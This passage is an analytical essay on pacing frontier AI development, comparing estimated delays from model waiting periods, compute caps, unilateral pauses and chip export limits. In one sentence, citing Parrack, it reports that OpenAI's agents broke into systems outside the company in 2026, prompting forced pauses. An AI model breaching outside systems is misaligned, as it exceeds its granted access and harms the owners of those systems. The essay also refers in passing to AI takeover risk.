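A waiting period has a larger effect if it applies to every new model, because the losses add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long it would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different measure, a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. This cap has the largest effect in the next table.

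| Measure | Estimated delay | Until what |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| | 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
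| | 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid self-improvement by AI |

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland says the figures for waiting periods are highly uncertain.

The training delay may also have benefits that the estimate of two to three days leaves out. Anthropic still gets six weeks to improve its security and prepare better alignment training before the run starts. If that work prevents the theft of the model's weights, the delay could be worth far more than a postponement of dangerous AI by two to three days. But it gives almost no extra time for work that has to finish before anyone builds dangerous AI, such as passing a law.

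### How much delay is enough?

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but a 60-day waiting period would add about four months. He might reply that the 60 days are only a starting point, since he wants a government agency to be able to lengthen the period substantially. He opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and companies can build it safely. He thinks the United States should use part of its lead to work on safety while staying ahead.

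The AI Futures Project wants to stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's main proposal would delay superintelligence to 2040. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, Lifland would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. Larsen and Dean expect the year gained from their cap to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a longer slowdown. Whether that first year is useful therefore depends mostly on diplomacy, which models of safety research can't predict.

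Häggström thinks Amodei's offer is nearly worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate AI's rapid self-improvement from the point of no return. Waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver needs to stop rather than slow to 85. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

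The comparison is good, but it leaves room for disagreement. Slowing down in fog shortens a car's stopping distance, which helps if the driver can see the edge before reaching it. Amodei expects outside evaluators and tests to give such a warning. If they can't, Häggström is right that slowing down a little does not make the drive safe. So the dispute is partly about how reliably tests can show that a model is dangerous.

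*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the research if the pause doesn't persuade others to join. That would limit what the company could lose. But Irving says the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its example was working, and companies aren't used to acting on such evidence.

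Alexander takes the other side. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he supports campaigning for a global pause but objects to a campaign that tells employees of AI companies to quit and raise the alarm. If there is no global pause, he wants to leave room for a plan in which the most careful companies race ahead and then use their lead to work on safety, releasing their AI just before less careful competitors catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is equivalent to a nationalist race, since in both cases people who think they are the good guys speed up so that they can be careful later. The plan also requires a lead, and if CA23 is right about the size of Anthropic's, the careful period would last a few weeks.

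### Could slowing down make things worse?

In a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Carl Shulman argues that a slowdown by the United States alone would narrow its lead over China, leaving both countries less room to be careful when AI becomes dangerous. He supports an international agreement but thinks an early American pause would use up time that would be more valuable later. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position, but he is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of development. He objects that nobody has defined what this means, so governments may adopt a bad version in a hurry.

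Another commenter on Sharpe's essay gave three ways Shulman could be wrong. China might gain such a large lead that it could be careful, it might feel less pressure and pause too, or it might slow down because it had been copying American models and smuggling American chips. Shulman thought the first two less likely. He accepted some truth in the third but expected the gap to close anyway.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give more weight to copying in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American ones, so weaker American models would give them less to learn from and less to steal. A slowdown could also protect the American lead by giving American companies time to improve their security. Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that they need this time, and that a lead means little if China can steal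 a model's weights overnight.

Choosing a slower pace may not delay a company much. Parrack notes that forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026, after its agents broke into systems outside the company. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, the company might finish at nearly the same time. Slowing down would then be less of a sacrifice for the company, but it would also give everyone else less extra time.

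Some people doubt that companies are trapped in a race. In the same discussion as Shulman, Matthew Barnett argued that extinction would also kill the people who run AI companies, so they already have good reason to choose a sensible speed. In his view, companies continue because they disagree with critics about the danger, not because they fear one another. His argument has some merit, and if he is right, convincing evidence of danger could slow a company down without a treaty. But a company that stops alone gives up its profits while its competitors' AI remains as dangerous as before, so it can have good reason to continue even if it would prefer that everyone stop.

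### Limits on chip exports

American limits on AI chip exports are a slowdown that one country imposes on another. Even if China eventually makes its own chips, as critics such as Jensen Huang warn, the limits may help if the United States needs its lead before then.

Recent estimates by Parrack put the United States only a few months ahead of China in AI research, but with about nine times as much computing power for AI. Copying partly explains how China stays so close, since a company can train on a competitor's answers without owning as many chips. The ninefold gap doesn't measure how much the limits have reduced China's chip supply, because American companies have spent enormous sums on chips and China would probably be behind even if it could buy freely.

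The shortage affects how much AI China can run as well as how good its best model is. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy or its defences. The advantage in research is smaller because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable.

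We can use those figures to estimate how much of its lead an American company would lose under Larsen and Dean's cap. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research. Suppose that an American company and its Chinese competitor both do this, and that the American company then cuts its share to 15 percent. It would have 18 percent less computing power for this research than its competitor, and by Parrack's estimate its research would be about 10 percent slower. At that rate, it would lose a little more than one month of its lead in a year. If the cap were 18 percent, the two companies would have equal computing power for this research.

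That is a small sacrifice for a year's delay, but it depends on the ratio of 3.5. Without the advantage in chips, the same cap would make American research less than half as fast as Chinese research. China could also pool its companies' chips, an objection Parrack discusses. So people who want a slowdown have a reason to support export limits, as Amodei does. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei is asking Congress to pass three bills on export limits. But Ord warns that the limits could backfire if dangerous AI is further off.

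### Do unused chips make up for lost time?

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the forum writer annawang (2026) prefers to delay a new model's use inside the company and let training continue, because researchers would accumulate better algorithms during a pause in training and progress would jump when training resumed.

Chips have a similar effect. A company can't save up computing time, since an hour in which a chip does nothing is gone. But if the company keeps buying chips during a pause, it will have more of them afterwards. Suppose its computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, which is close to Parrack's estimate. Research then gets twice as fast every year. A one-year pause that begins k years before dangerous AI would have arrived delays it by

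log₂(1 + 2⁻ᵏ)

years, because the company makes up the missed work at its later, higher speed.

| When the one-year pause begins | Delay |
|---|---|
| Just before dangerous AI would arrive | 12 months |
| 1 year before | 7 months |
| 2 years before | 4 months |
| 3 years before | 2 months |

An early pause may thus gain only a sixth of its length, or two months for a one-year pause. It could still be useful, because safety researchers could spend the whole year using all the chips that would have gone into making AI more capable. That would greatly help safety work that is short of computing power, but work that has to go through slow stages in order would gain only the two months.

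The loss would be smaller if investors bought fewer chips during the pause, as they might if they thought it would last. The loss could be larger if researchers also found better algorithms in the meantime. The draft treaty would restrict research to prevent that, but it would leave the chips in place.

Under a cap, unlike a pause, the company keeps doing some research. If a company's total computing power doubles every six months, cutting the share for capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent leaves about as much for that research as the company had a year earlier. This rough calculation agrees with Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay. Most of the chips would serve customers, whose payments would help the company afford a longer slowdown but could also buy more chips. If the government then lifted the cap overnight, the company could move its chips back to research and roughly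 double its speed. Raising the cap in small steps would avoid that jump and give evaluators time to test each new model before the next increase.
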